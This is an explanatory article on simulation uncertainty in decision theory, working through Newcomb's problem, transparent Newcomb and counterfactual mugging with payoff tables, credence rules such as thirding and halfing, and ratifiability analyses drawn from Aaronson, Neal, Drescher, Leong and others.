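# Simulation uncertainty in transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging

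## The simulation argument in Newcomb's original problem

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and desires. Some of its most disputed cases, of which Newcomb's problem is the best known, involve a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Since the mid-2000s, several writers have proposed that an agent facing a predictor should doubt whether it is the real person. A good enough predictor might work by simulating the person, and the simulated person would face what looks like the same choice in the same room. Simulation uncertainty is the agent's doubt about whether it is the real person or the simulated one. If that doubt is reasonable, it may change what the agent should do, because a simulated person's choice causes the prediction.

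### The two boxes

Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes before an agent, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. The predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left it empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except which forecast the predictor made.

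*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates Nozick's difficulty as a conflict between two lines of reasoning that both seem valid. One favors taking only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both boxes nearly always find the opaque one empty and leave with $1,000. The other favors taking both, because the money is already in place and the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever it contains.

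The second line of reasoning follows causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, given what one now believes. Let *q* be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Neither act can alter what the predictor did earlier, so *q* is the same for both. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 for every value of *q*, so the agent does not need to estimate *q*. On the rival view, evidential decision theory (EDT), the value of an act is what the agent should expect to get on learning that it had performed the act. For a predictor who is right nine times in ten, Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that this value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

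Another way to assess the choice is to compare policies from a standpoint before any evidence arrived. A policy is a rule that assigns an act, or probabilities of acts, to each thing the agent might observe. The updateless verdict is whatever the policy with the highest expected value from that earlier standpoint tells the agent to do. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes the same thing whether or not the opaque box is full, so the policies are to one-box, to two-box, or to mix the two with some probability. Against a predictor who never errs, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, and the updateless verdict is to one-box.

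The value of a policy here covers everything that goes along with having it, including the predictor's forecast. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that a strictly causal assessment made in advance could lead to a different choice. If the predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, an agent who later used CDT to pick a policy would still pick two-boxing, because adopting a policy would not change that DNA.

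Many causal theorists accept that CDT and the updateless verdict differ in Newcomb's problem, but deny that this is a fault. On their view, a rational act need not match the policy one would have chosen beforehand. Being a one-boxer may well be profitable, and someone who expects to meet the predictor may have good reason to become one in time, but two-boxing is still the rational act once the boxes are set. In the dialogue in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the one-boxer asks why the two-boxer is not rich, and the two-boxer answers that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational dispositions and that it is too late to do anything about it. *Newcomb University* lists similar replies for a causal theorist whose choices keep getting him electric shocks. Every outcome typically open to him includes a shock, so he need not be embarrassed at choosing the milder one. If he is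 irrational at all, the fault may lie in his failure to become someone who chooses differently.

A theorist of this kind does not need CDT to agree with the updateless verdict and will not count disagreement against CDT. The simulation argument should still interest them, because its proponents derive one-boxing from CDT as it stands, without adding a requirement that acts conform to earlier policies.

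### An agent who might be the simulation

In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson starts by asking what the predictor would have to know. An agent can base its choice on anything. Aaronson imagines someone who remembers a summer camp, a counsellor's name and a hidden candy bar, counts the letters, gets an odd number and therefore takes one box. A predictor who reliably foresees such choices could foresee anything else about the person too. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with the problems in computer science whose solution would solve every other problem in their class. He concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation detailed enough to be a copy of the agent. The agent then cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy, even by pinching itself, because the copy does the same. Given that uncertainty,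 Aaronson argues, the agent should open only the million-dollar box.

The statistician Radford Neal reached the same conclusion in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), where he also warned against thought experiments that grant one fantastic assumption and then reason as if the rest of the world were ordinary. Neal writes that he would find the case for two-boxing convincing if he ignored how the predictor could be so accurate. He argues that the only plausible method is to measure the agent's brain in great detail and simulate what the agent will do. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation is also conscious, and the agent can't know that it isn't the simulation. Nozick had supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would surely advise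 taking both. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, because the predictor may have simulated the agent without the friend, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking only one box.

Neal adds that he had written a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected, and that Aaronson and a blogger called Count Iblis had each found it independently. Even earlier, in 1979, David Lewis wrote that someone could predict his choice by putting a replica of him in a replica of his predicament. In his 2026 paper, Neal finds it strange that writers who discussed such replicas showed no awareness that the agent might be the replica.

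Neither original text contains a calculation, but the later papers by Neal and by Cooper and colleagues do. The entries below are the dollars paid to the real agent in each of the four situations the person deliberating might be in.

| | You are real; the simulated agent took one box | You are real; the simulated agent took both | You are simulated; the real agent will take one box | You are simulated; the real agent will take both |
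|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −1,000 | −1,000 | +1,000,000 | +1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer wins in every column. For the real agent it is better by $1,000, as before. For the simulated agent one-boxing is better by $1,000,000, because the simulated choice determines whether the predictor fills the box. The gain is the same whatever the other agent does, so only the agent's credence in being simulated matters. At even credence, one-boxing comes out ahead by

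0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and with these payoffs any credence above 1 in 1,001 is enough. Neal notes that two agents make this choice, so if both one-box, the total benefit is twice $499,500, or $999,000. As one would hope, this equals the difference in payoff between the two policies when the predictor never errs.

The simulation argument involves no backward causation, though some readers suspect it does. The discussion under *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post whose author arrived at the argument independently, answers them by giving the order of events. The predictor scans the person and runs the simulation, the simulated person chooses, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and only then does the real person choose. In that discussion, Neal compares the agent to somebody who knows from family lore that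 they descend from a famous person but is unsure whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Such uncertainty is ordinary and poses no problem for CDT.

### What the argument assumes

The figure of $499,500 depends on four assumptions:

- The predictor's model of the agent is something the agent could be.
- The simulated agent observes what the real agent observes.
- The simulated agent cares about the real agent's money.
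- The agent has non-negligible credence in being the simulated agent.

Readers of Aaronson's post quickly challenged his claim about the predictor's model. One objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes the person takes, and that modelling a small part of the brain might suffice for that. Aaronson answered that the choice could depend on any memory or feeling, so whoever can forecast the choice can forecast the rest. Another commenter doubted that people, with their limited computing power, can really base a choice on any aspect of their experience. This objection seems fair, because Aaronson's argument concerns what an agent could do, whereas a predictor earns a good record by being right about what agents actually do, and few of them base their choice on arbitrary details such as a count of letters. *Notes on can you control the past* describes a predictor who cannot work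 out what a person would draw but can easily foresee whether that person one-boxes. In that case, what existed in the past is the person's decision procedure applied to a simple abstract problem, without the person's experiences, and it is much less clear that an agent could wonder whether it is such a procedure.

Opinions differ on how far the argument holds when the predictor's model of the agent has so little detail. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, in which case a bare prediction would count as much as a conscious copy. Neal thinks the argument requires a conscious simulation. If a predictor sorts people by traits such as schooling or blood pressure and looks up what similar people usually do, there is no simulation that the agent could be, and CDT still recommends two-boxing. He would treat an unconscious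 simulation the same way, because an agent that knows it is conscious knows it is not one. But he thinks accuracy of around 99.99 percent would require simulating the person's thoughts in detail. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, but Neal thinks one could in principle create a conscious entity quite similar to the person, though he describes this view as only somewhat informed.

The requirement that both agents observe the same things is easy to meet in the original problem. The predictor must simulate the room as well as the person, down to details such as whether a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. But neither agent sees into the opaque box before choosing, so the predictor can run the simulation without deciding what the box contains. In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader of Aaronson asked what the simulated person would find on opening it.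 The forum post suggests something like static, followed by the end of the simulation. Nothing the simulated person discovers after choosing can affect the choice, but a difference visible beforehand can. If the real room had a clock on the wall and the simulated room had none, agents who saw the clock would know that they were real, and CDT would favour two-boxing by $1,000 again.

Then there is the question of whose payoff the simulated agent wants to increase. The table counts dollars paid to the real agent in every column, including the columns in which the person deliberating is simulated and will never spend any of them. Suppose instead that the simulated agent cares only about itself. Its existence will presumably end soon after the choice, whichever way it chooses, so one-boxing gains it nothing. The sum becomes

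0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$500,

and CDT recommends two-boxing. Raising the credence in being simulated does not help. At 99 percent the agent still loses an expected $10 by one-boxing, because the only situation in which its choice matters to it is the one in which it is real. The argument collapses completely, even though the predictor is as accurate as before and the agent just as unsure who it is.

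Proponents have dealt with this in different ways. In Aaronson's version, the agent's goal is, "by assumption", to maximise the earnings of the person in the real world. Neal, in 2006, supposed that the simulated agent has sympathy for the real one, or that the agent had always meant to give the money to a worthy charity. The charity version is cleaner, since the cause is just as worthy if the donor turns out to be a simulation, but it doesn't cover a person who wants the million for themselves, which is the case most readers have in mind. The forum post acknowledges that the assumption may be where the theory fails, and defends it mainly as behaviour a designer would want to build into an agent.

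In 2026 Neal went further and doubted whether a self-interested simulation is even coherent. Such an agent would need a concern for "me" that is separate from concern for people who closely resemble me. But Neal argues that who I am changes from minute to minute, so this kind of egoism would undermine itself by leaving a person indifferent to their own future self. The argument is not decisive, because a person's later self grows out of their present self, while the real and simulated agents are two branches from a common past. An egoist can consistently care about their later self but not about the other branch. Still, with these payoffs, Neal's assumption requires the simulated agent to have very little concern for the real one. If it values a dollar in the real agent's hands at more than a tenth of a cent in its own, one-boxing is still the better choice at even credence. This threshold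 is low because of the thousand-to-one ratio between the boxes, and it is higher in other problems.

### How much credence, and given which policy

If the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, even credence between being the real agent and being the simulated one is easy to justify, because there are two agents and nothing to tell them apart. When the number of agents depends on chance, philosophers disagree about how to divide credence and have proposed two competing rules.

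Thirding, also called the self-indication assumption, sets credence in proportion to the expected number of agents in each position. Halfing keeps the prior odds between possible worlds and divides each world's share among the agents in it. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. On each waking, a thirder gives heads a credence of 1/3, because one in three of the expected wakings follows heads. A halfer stays at 1/2, because the woman already knew that she would wake at least once.

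Cooper and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs no simulation and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and uses the result to decide whether to fill the box. An agent could be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails, and the expected number of agents in each position is one half. Thirding therefore gives each position a credence of 1/3. Halfing gives 1/2 to being real after heads and splits the rest evenly between the two tails positions, so the credence in being simulated is 1/4.

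With $1,000 in the transparent box the disagreement has no practical effect, as both figures are far above 1 in 1,001. Put $400,000 there and it does:

| | Expected gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 ≈ $66,667 |
| CDT with halfing | 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000 |
| Comparison of policies in advance | $750,000 − $650,000 = $100,000 |

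Thirding agrees with the updateless verdict because there are 1.5 agents in expectation, and 1.5 times $66,667 is $100,000. Halfing disagrees because it gives the tails world no extra credence for containing a second agent, and so underweights the position from which the agent can influence the prediction.

An agent's best act can also depend on what it expects to do in its other positions. This does not happen in the original problem, where the gain from one-boxing is the same whatever the other agent does. It does happen in a case Neal considers, where the predictor runs three simulations, each able to randomise independently, and goes with the majority. Suppose the agent is certain that it one-boxes in every position. If it is one of the simulated agents, the other two already make a majority, so its choice changes nothing. If it is the real agent, taking both boxes gains it $1,000. An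 agent who is certain that it will one-box therefore has a causal reason to take both boxes.

A ratifiable policy is one that gives the agent no such reason. More exactly, every act to which the policy assigns positive probability must have the best expected causal consequences, on the assumption that the agent follows the policy everywhere else. With three simulations, certain one-boxing fails this test. One-boxing with probability *p* passes if it leaves the agent indifferent between the two acts. There are three chances in four of being simulated, and a simulated agent's choice is decisive only when the other two simulations split, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The condition is therefore

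3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 = 1/4 × $1,000.

One solution is *p* ≈ 0.99983. This is also the best policy in advance, worth eight cents more than one-boxing for certain. The equation has a second solution near 0.00017. Certain two-boxing is also ratifiable, because if every other simulated agent two-boxes, no single one can get the box filled, and the real agent gains $1,000 by two-boxing. So an agent who follows CDT could settle on the best policy or on one worth $1,000. In general, the claim that CDT matches the updateless verdict means only that the best policy is among the ratifiable ones. Even that has to be proved, under conditions discussed after the individual cases.

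### What the harder cases add

In Newcomb's original problem, the agent chooses before seeing anything that bears on the prediction. In the transparent version, both boxes are transparent, and we can suppose the agent sees the million. Neal reports that advocates of both CDT and EDT widely consider two-boxing rational here. Functional decision theory, on which the agent asks what would happen if its decision theory recommended one act or another, can recommend leaving the $1,000 behind. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion, observes that the visible million is irrelevant on this theory. Simulation uncertainty may offer a less drastic route to one-boxing, since an agent who sees a full box may be a simulated agent to whom the predictor is showing one. But the predictor now has to decide what to show the simulated agent before it knows what the real box will contain. *Thoughts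 on the transparent Newcomb’s problem* considers how different simulation schemes might affect the way CDT and EDT handle the case.

The simulation argument requires more of the agent in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and, on one outcome, asks the agent for money. On the other outcome, it pays a large reward if it predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. An agent who is asked for money is also told that the coin fell the wrong way, so the branch with the reward seems not to have happened. Simulation uncertainty gives this agent a causal reason to pay only if the agent takes seriously the possibility that it is a simulation running in the other branch and that what it was just told about the coin is false.

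## Transparent Newcomb: choosing after seeing a full box

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. If the agent sees the million, it can take only the large box and leave with $1,000,000, or take both and leave with $1,001,000. The agent seems to have no remaining uncertainty, which is a problem for an argument that depends on it.

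Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, an early statement of CDT, described a subject who takes the contents of the large box, learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Much of the recent discussion goes back to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a forum post about timeless decision theory, a rival to CDT, credits him with a version in which the boxes are transparent and the predictor occasionally makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues place his book among attempts to justify one-boxing by holding that a choice influences both the act and the prediction in a more than evidential sense. In the simulation argument, an agent influences only one of these, depending on whether it is the real agent or the simulated one.

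### What the predictor predicts

In the original problem, the agent sees the same thing whatever the large box holds, so the predictor only has to forecast whether it will one-box. In the transparent version, the agent may act differently depending on what it sees. Dawn Drescher, who has written about simulation uncertainty in this problem, names the four policies available without randomisation. A one-boxer takes only the large box whatever it holds, and a two-boxer always takes both. A conformist takes only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, and a rebel does the reverse.

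The Arbital entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that no predictor can follow the rule "fill the large box if and only if the agent will one-box" for every possible agent. A rebel takes both boxes if the large box is full and only the large box if it is empty, so the predictor breaks the rule either way. A conformist acts as predicted in either case, so the rule does not determine whether the predictor should fill the box.

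Arbital therefore makes the rule conditional. The predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box *on seeing a full box*. Whether the agent would do so is a fact about the agent even if the box it actually sees is empty. One could equally well base the rule on the response to an empty box, or require one-boxing on both displays. If the predictor never errs, the four policies earn the following amounts in dollars.

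| Policy | Rule about a full box | Rule about an empty box | Rule requiring one-boxing on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conformist | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rebel | 0 | 1,001,000 | 0 |

An updateless agent who sees a full box takes only that box under Arbital's rule, but takes both boxes under the rule about an empty box. So an author who says only that the predictor "predicts one-boxing" hasn't given the reader enough information to solve the problem.

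### Why CDT and EDT are both said to take both boxes

Seeing the full box changes EDT's reasoning but not CDT's, under which taking both boxes is still better by $1,000. In the original problem, EDT favours one-boxing because a decision to one-box is evidence that the opaque box contains the million. An agent who can see the million is almost certain that the box is full whichever act it chooses, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it imagines taking both, it should conclude that the predictor has made a mistake, not that the money is an illusion.

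A good predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty. Followers of EDT therefore hardly ever see a full box, as Arbital notes, and usually leave with $1,000, like followers of CDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, uses this result against EDT. EDT's defenders have long asked causal theorists why they aren't rich if they're so smart. In a world of transparent Newcomb problems, followers of some third theory could ask both the same question.

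Causal theorists can again answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis conceded that evidential theorists could consistently reject this answer in the original problem. If an agent expects the predictor to have rewarded one choice, that gives the agent an evidential reason to make it, so on their view the predictor cannot openly reward irrationality. But this argument works only if the agent does not yet know whether the million is there. In transparent Newcomb, the predictor rewards people for what they would do after seeing whether it is there, when they no longer have an evidential reason to one-box. Evidential theorists who take both boxes therefore also have to answer that the predictor rewards irrationality.

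Some philosophers think this result is right and needs no excuse. Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius called people who one-box here "insane". Greene traces the dispute to what each side would vary in an experiment. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more if the act varies while the contents of the boxes stay fixed, but theories that recommend one-boxing earn far more if the decision theory people follow varies and the predictor responds to it. The simulation argument is unusual because it supports one-boxing even though it is based on comparing single acts, as CDT requires. It relies on doubt about what the agent has learned from seeing the money.

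### One simulation, shown a full box

Suppose the predictor applies Arbital's rule literally. It runs one simulation of the agent, in which both boxes are visible and the large one appears to be full. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor fills the real one. Otherwise, the predictor leaves the real one empty. Then the real agent looks and chooses. The million that the simulated agent sees is part of the test, and the predictor displays it before deciding whether to fill the real box.

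Let *p* be the probability that the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box, and assume that it takes both boxes when the large box is empty. This assumption is safe because the simulated agent always sees a full box, so an agent that sees an empty one must be real and loses nothing by taking the $1,000.

The simulated agent always sees a full box, and the real agent sees one with probability *p*. The expected number of agents seeing a full box is therefore 1 in the simulation and *p* in reality. Under thirding, an agent who sees a full box has credence 1/(1 + *p*) that it is the simulation and *p*/(1 + *p*) that it is real.

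If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing fills the real box. The real agent then sees a million, follows the same policy, and receives $1,001,000 − $1,000*p* on average. If the simulated agent takes both boxes, the real agent finds the large box empty and receives $1,000. So one-boxing gains $1,000,000 − $1,000*p* for an agent who is the simulation, and it loses $1,000 for an agent who is real. Weighting these amounts by the credences, one-boxing is better by

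1/(1 + *p*) × (1,000,000 − 1,000*p*) − *p*/(1 + *p*) × 1,000 = (1,000,000 − 2,000*p*)/(1 + *p*) dollars.

| Probability *p* of one-boxing on seeing a full box | Credence in being the simulation | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | $666,000 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $499,000 |

The gain is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1, so the agent does better by one-boxing whatever it expects to do. Certain one-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable response to a full box. An updateless agent would also choose it, because the policy's expected value, judged in advance, is $1,000 + $1,000,000*p* − $1,000*p*², which is highest at *p* = 1. The slope of this expression is 1,000,000 − 2,000*p*, the numerator of the gain.

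The agreement also holds when the best policy is less obvious. If the small box contains $600,000, the numerator becomes 1,000,000 − 1,200,000*p*, which is zero at *p* = 5/6. An agent certain to one-box would now have a causal reason to take both boxes, and an agent certain to take both would have a reason to one-box. Only one-boxing with probability 5/6 is ratifiable. This is also the best policy in advance, worth about $1,016,667, because the simulated and real agents randomise independently, so the simulated agent will sometimes take one box when the real agent takes both.

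Halfers can agree with all of this. There are always two agents, one simulated and one real, and the two rules for dividing credence differ only when the number of agents varies. A halfer who splits credence evenly between the two agents and updates on seeing a full box also gets 1/(1 + *p*). Some halfers count only the agents who share their current observation, and they get 1 − *p*/2, which is never lower than 1/(1 + *p*).

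In the top row of the table, the agent is sure to take both boxes. If it sees a full box, it should conclude that it is the simulation, because the simulated agent would take both boxes, the predictor would leave the real box empty, and the real agent would never see a million. It should therefore also conclude that there is no real money in the box yet and that its own choice will determine whether there ever is, even though seeing the money seemed to remove the last doubt about two-boxing.

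This conclusion undermines the commitment that led to it, because an agent certain of being the simulation can get the real agent $1,000,000 by one-boxing. Once the agent decides to one-box, its credence in being the simulation drops to one half, because a real one-boxer also sees a full box. One-boxing is still better by $499,000, so the agent has no reason to change back. The agent therefore has to know what it would do to judge whether it is the simulation, whereas in the opaque version with one simulation its credence was one half whatever it planned to do.

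A committed two-boxer who sees a full box might prefer to think that the predictor has made a mistake, which is a more ordinary explanation than being in a simulation. Arbital's version allows for mistakes, since its predictor is right about 99 percent of the time. Suppose the predictor does the opposite of what the simulation indicates one time in a hundred. The simulated two-boxer always sees a full box, and the real one sees it once in a hundred times. The odds are therefore still 100 to 1 in favour of being the simulation, and one-boxing is better by about $970,000.

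The agent may also doubt that the predictor uses simulations. Suppose it thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the predictor does, and otherwise expects some other method with the same error rate. For a committed two-boxer who sees a full box, the two explanations are equally likely under thirding, while a halfer would give the simulation about one chance in three. The agent could reasonably have ignored the possibility of a simulation before looking, but that possibility becomes serious once it sees a full box, because the sight would be so surprising otherwise.

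All of this assumes, as in the original problem, that the simulated agent wants the real agent to have the money. If it cares only about itself, the numerator becomes −1,000*p*. Always taking both boxes is then ratifiable again, though a committed two-boxer who sees a full box will be certain it is the simulation and will not care what it does.

### A rule about the empty box

Suppose instead that the predictor shows the simulation an empty large box, and fills the real one if the simulated agent takes only that empty box and leaves the $1,000. Agents who see a full box then know that they are real and take both boxes for $1,001,000, so the difficult choice is the one facing agents who see an empty box.

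Let *r* be the probability of taking only the large box when it is empty. The simulated agent always sees an empty box, and the real agent sees one with probability 1 − *r*, so the credence in being the simulation is 1/(2 − *r*). A simulated agent who leaves the $1,000 gets the real agent $1,001,000. If it takes the $1,000 instead, the real agent faces an empty box and earns $1,000 × (1 − *r*) on average. A real agent who leaves the $1,000 simply loses it. Altogether, leaving the $1,000 is better by

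(999,000 + 2,000*r*)/(2 − *r*) dollars,

which rises from $499,500 at *r* = 0 to $1,001,000 at *r* = 1. The only ratifiable policy is to leave the $1,000 on seeing an empty box and to take both boxes on seeing a full one. This is the rebel's policy, the best in the table above for a rule of this kind.

Updateless agents are often said to give up $1,000 for nothing in return, and in this variant their policy does require it. If the predictor never errs, only the simulated agent has to do this. But with an error rate of one in a hundred, one real rebel in a hundred will see an empty box, leave the $1,000 and get nothing, whereas an agent who one-boxes in front of a full box still gets $1,000,000. CDT with thirding supports the rebel here too, because for every 101 agents with this policy who see an empty box, 100 are simulations whose choice will almost certainly bring the real agent $1,001,000.

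### One-boxing on both displays

The match is less reassuring when the predictor requires one-boxing on both displays. Suppose it runs two simulations, one shown a full box and the other an empty box, and fills the real box only if both simulated agents take one box. The best policy in advance is to always one-box, which is worth $1,000,000, and this policy is ratifiable. An agent following it who sees a full box is equally likely to be real or simulated, and expects to get $499,500 more by one-boxing than by two-boxing. If the agent sees an empty box, it must be a simulation, since the real box will be full, and one-boxing gains $1,000,000.

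Always taking both boxes is also ratifiable, though it earns only $1,000. If an agent who expects to take both on either display sees a full box, it is certain that it is a simulation. One-boxing would not change the payoff, because the other simulation, shown an empty box, will take both and the predictor will leave the real box empty anyway. If the agent sees an empty box, it gives equal credence to being the simulation shown an empty box and being the real agent. As the simulation, it again cannot get the real box filled by itself, and as the real agent, it would give up $1,000 by one-boxing. One-boxing therefore loses an expected $500.

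| The agent expects | Gain from one-boxing on seeing a full box | Gain from one-boxing on seeing an empty box | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| always to take both | $0 | −$500 | $1,000 |
| always to take one | $499,500 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The trap arises because CDT assesses one choice at a time. In an appendix on agents with several possible observations, Cooper and colleagues apply their test separately at each observation, holding the policy at the others fixed. Filling the box takes two changes, one for each display, and neither helps without the other. An agent that compares whole policies in advance can make both changes together. The same lack of coordination can occur with only one observation, as with the three simulations and the majority vote in the original problem.

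With a perfect predictor, a small change can move a two-boxer to one-boxing. On seeing a full box, it is indifferent between the two choices, and even the slightest chance that it would leave the $1,000 on seeing an empty box makes one-boxing better. Once it thinks it has more than about a one in a thousand chance of one-boxing when the box is full, one-boxing becomes better when the box is empty too. Every further adjustment then moves it towards the million.

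The trap is harder to escape if the predictor makes errors. Suppose it does the opposite of what it intended one time in a hundred. A committed two-boxer who sees a full box might then be a real person whom the predictor has misjudged. One-boxing therefore loses it an expected $9.90, which breaks the tie in favour of taking both boxes. The agent would have a reason to change only if it expected to one-box in front of an empty box at least about once in 100,000 times. An agent with even slight doubts about its own consistency would probably meet this condition, but one that is quite certain of itself, as theorists often assume ideal agents to be, would go on collecting $1,000.

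### Dawn Drescher's simulation schemes

Dawn Drescher began by asking whether an EDT agent that wants the million must adopt an updateless theory. She first considered a precommitment. Before looking into the boxes, the agent puts $1,001 in escrow and gets it back only by one-boxing, so two-boxing for the extra $1,000 would leave it a dollar worse off. But an agent that considers only its present choice sees no advantage in the escrow, because one-boxing pays a million with or without it. An agent that foresees its own later choices might see one, though Drescher was not sure that EDT, as usually understood, allows such foresight. Simulation uncertainty seemed to her to give an EDT agent a reason to one-box even without an opportunity to precommit.

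She distinguishes three ways a predictor might simulate the agent. With one simulation, it tests only the full display or only the empty one. With two, it tests both and acts on the result if the agent makes the same choice each time. In her intermediate scheme, "1.5" simulations, the predictor starts with either display and stops if the agent's choice fits it, meaning the agent takes one box when the large box is full or both when it is empty. Otherwise, it tests the other display. When a scheme gives no clear answer, the predictor falls back on a default. The table shows what the real large box will hold.

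| Policy | One simulation, full display | One simulation, empty display | 1.5, full display first | 1.5, empty display first | Two simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | million | million | million | million | million |
| Two-boxer | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Conformist | million | nothing | million | nothing | default |
| Rebel | nothing | million | default | default | default |

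She gives two reasons for thinking that CDT and EDT will one-box under such schemes. First, even a small credence in being simulated should be enough, because the simulated agent can increase the payoff a thousandfold. Second, the credence isn't small. With two simulations and one real agent, thirding and halfing both give 2/3. For the 1.5 scheme, she assumes even odds on which display comes first and lists five positions an agent who sees a full box might be in, three of them simulated. Thirding counts all five equally, so the credence is 3/5. Halfing assigns 1/2 to each possible world and splits it among the agents there, which gives 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12.

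These figures do not take account of the agent's policy. With two simulations, 2/3 is the right credence before the agent looks. A one-boxer who then sees a full box could be either the real agent or the simulation that was shown a full box, so its credence in being a simulation falls to 1/2. A two-boxer who sees a full box can be certain of being a simulation. The credences after seeing a full box are the same in the 1.5 scheme. Drescher's conclusion that the credence is substantial still holds, since it is at least 1/2 in all these cases.

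Her other reason is weaker, because a simulated agent can increase the payoff only if its choice makes a difference, which depends on the default. If the default is to leave the box empty, two simulations produce exactly the rule that requires one-boxing on both displays. A committed two-boxer who sees a full box is then certain of being a simulation, but cannot get the real box filled by changing that one choice. In the 1.5 scheme with the same default, by contrast, a committed two-boxer who sees a full box knows that it is the first simulation, and it can end the test and get the real box filled by taking one box.

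If the default is to fill the box, one-boxing is no longer even the best policy, because a rebel gets the million by default under both schemes and takes the $1,000 as well. CDT also doesn't support one-boxing on a full display for an agent who expects to one-box on either display. If the agent is a simulation and takes both boxes, its choice on the empty display still leads the predictor to fill the box, and if it is the real agent, taking both boxes gains it $1,000.

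Drescher's main caveat is that she does not know whether agents following CDT or EDT would realise that they choose alike at every stage. This is indeed the problem for CDT, because a CDT agent can be sure that its other selves will choose as it does and still treat their choices as fixed when it assesses a change to its own.

### Whether "you see" covers the simulation

In all these calculations, the words "you see a full box" may describe a simulated agent. Chris Leong objects, in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* and the discussion that followed, that the problem is usually stated as you seeing a full box, not as you or a simulation of you seeing one. Leong accepts the second reading, but thinks people adopt it without noticing that it needs a defence.

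Leong's own defence starts from the fact that, with a perfect predictor, anyone who really sees a full box will one-box. Taken literally, the description allows only one act, so there is nothing to decide. To recover a choice, we have to give up an assumption, usually that the agent is really in the situation described. We can then compare an agent who sees a full box and takes only that box with an agent who would have taken both and therefore really sees an empty one. Leong considers it a matter of social convention, not mathematics, that we still call this the same problem.

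One reader replied with a short computer program in which a predictor shows a simulated full box to a simulated agent, the agent takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. The program contains no contradiction, so two-boxing is a consistent outcome. Leong answered that a program, like a proof, establishes only what follows from its premises, and that one must still show that these premises match the problem people had in mind. The reader then agreed that they had no real disagreement.

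CDT's verdict depends largely on which reading is correct. If the agent knows that it is real, its credence in being the simulation is zero, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. The policy of one-boxing on seeing a full box is still worth $1 million in advance, so CDT and the updateless verdict differ again. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the literal reading involves no contradiction, because it describes one of the few two-boxers who profit from the predictor's mistake.

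But the literal reading requires the agent to know that it is real, because CDT works with what the agent believes. Seeing the money cannot provide that knowledge when the simulation sees the same thing. Leong says that he takes an outside observer's viewpoint, and does not claim that the agent could tell the difference. So the wording of the problem does not rule out simulation uncertainty. To rule it out, the agent must have some evidence that the simulation lacks.

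Another of Leong's objections is harder to answer. He thinks people who say the agent could be in the simulation are confused, because a predictor may need to simulate only the parts of a mind that deal with decision problems. The simulation could even have desires opposite to the agent's and reason so badly that it still makes the same choice. Such a simulated agent would not want the real agent to have the million, so the calculation would not apply to it.

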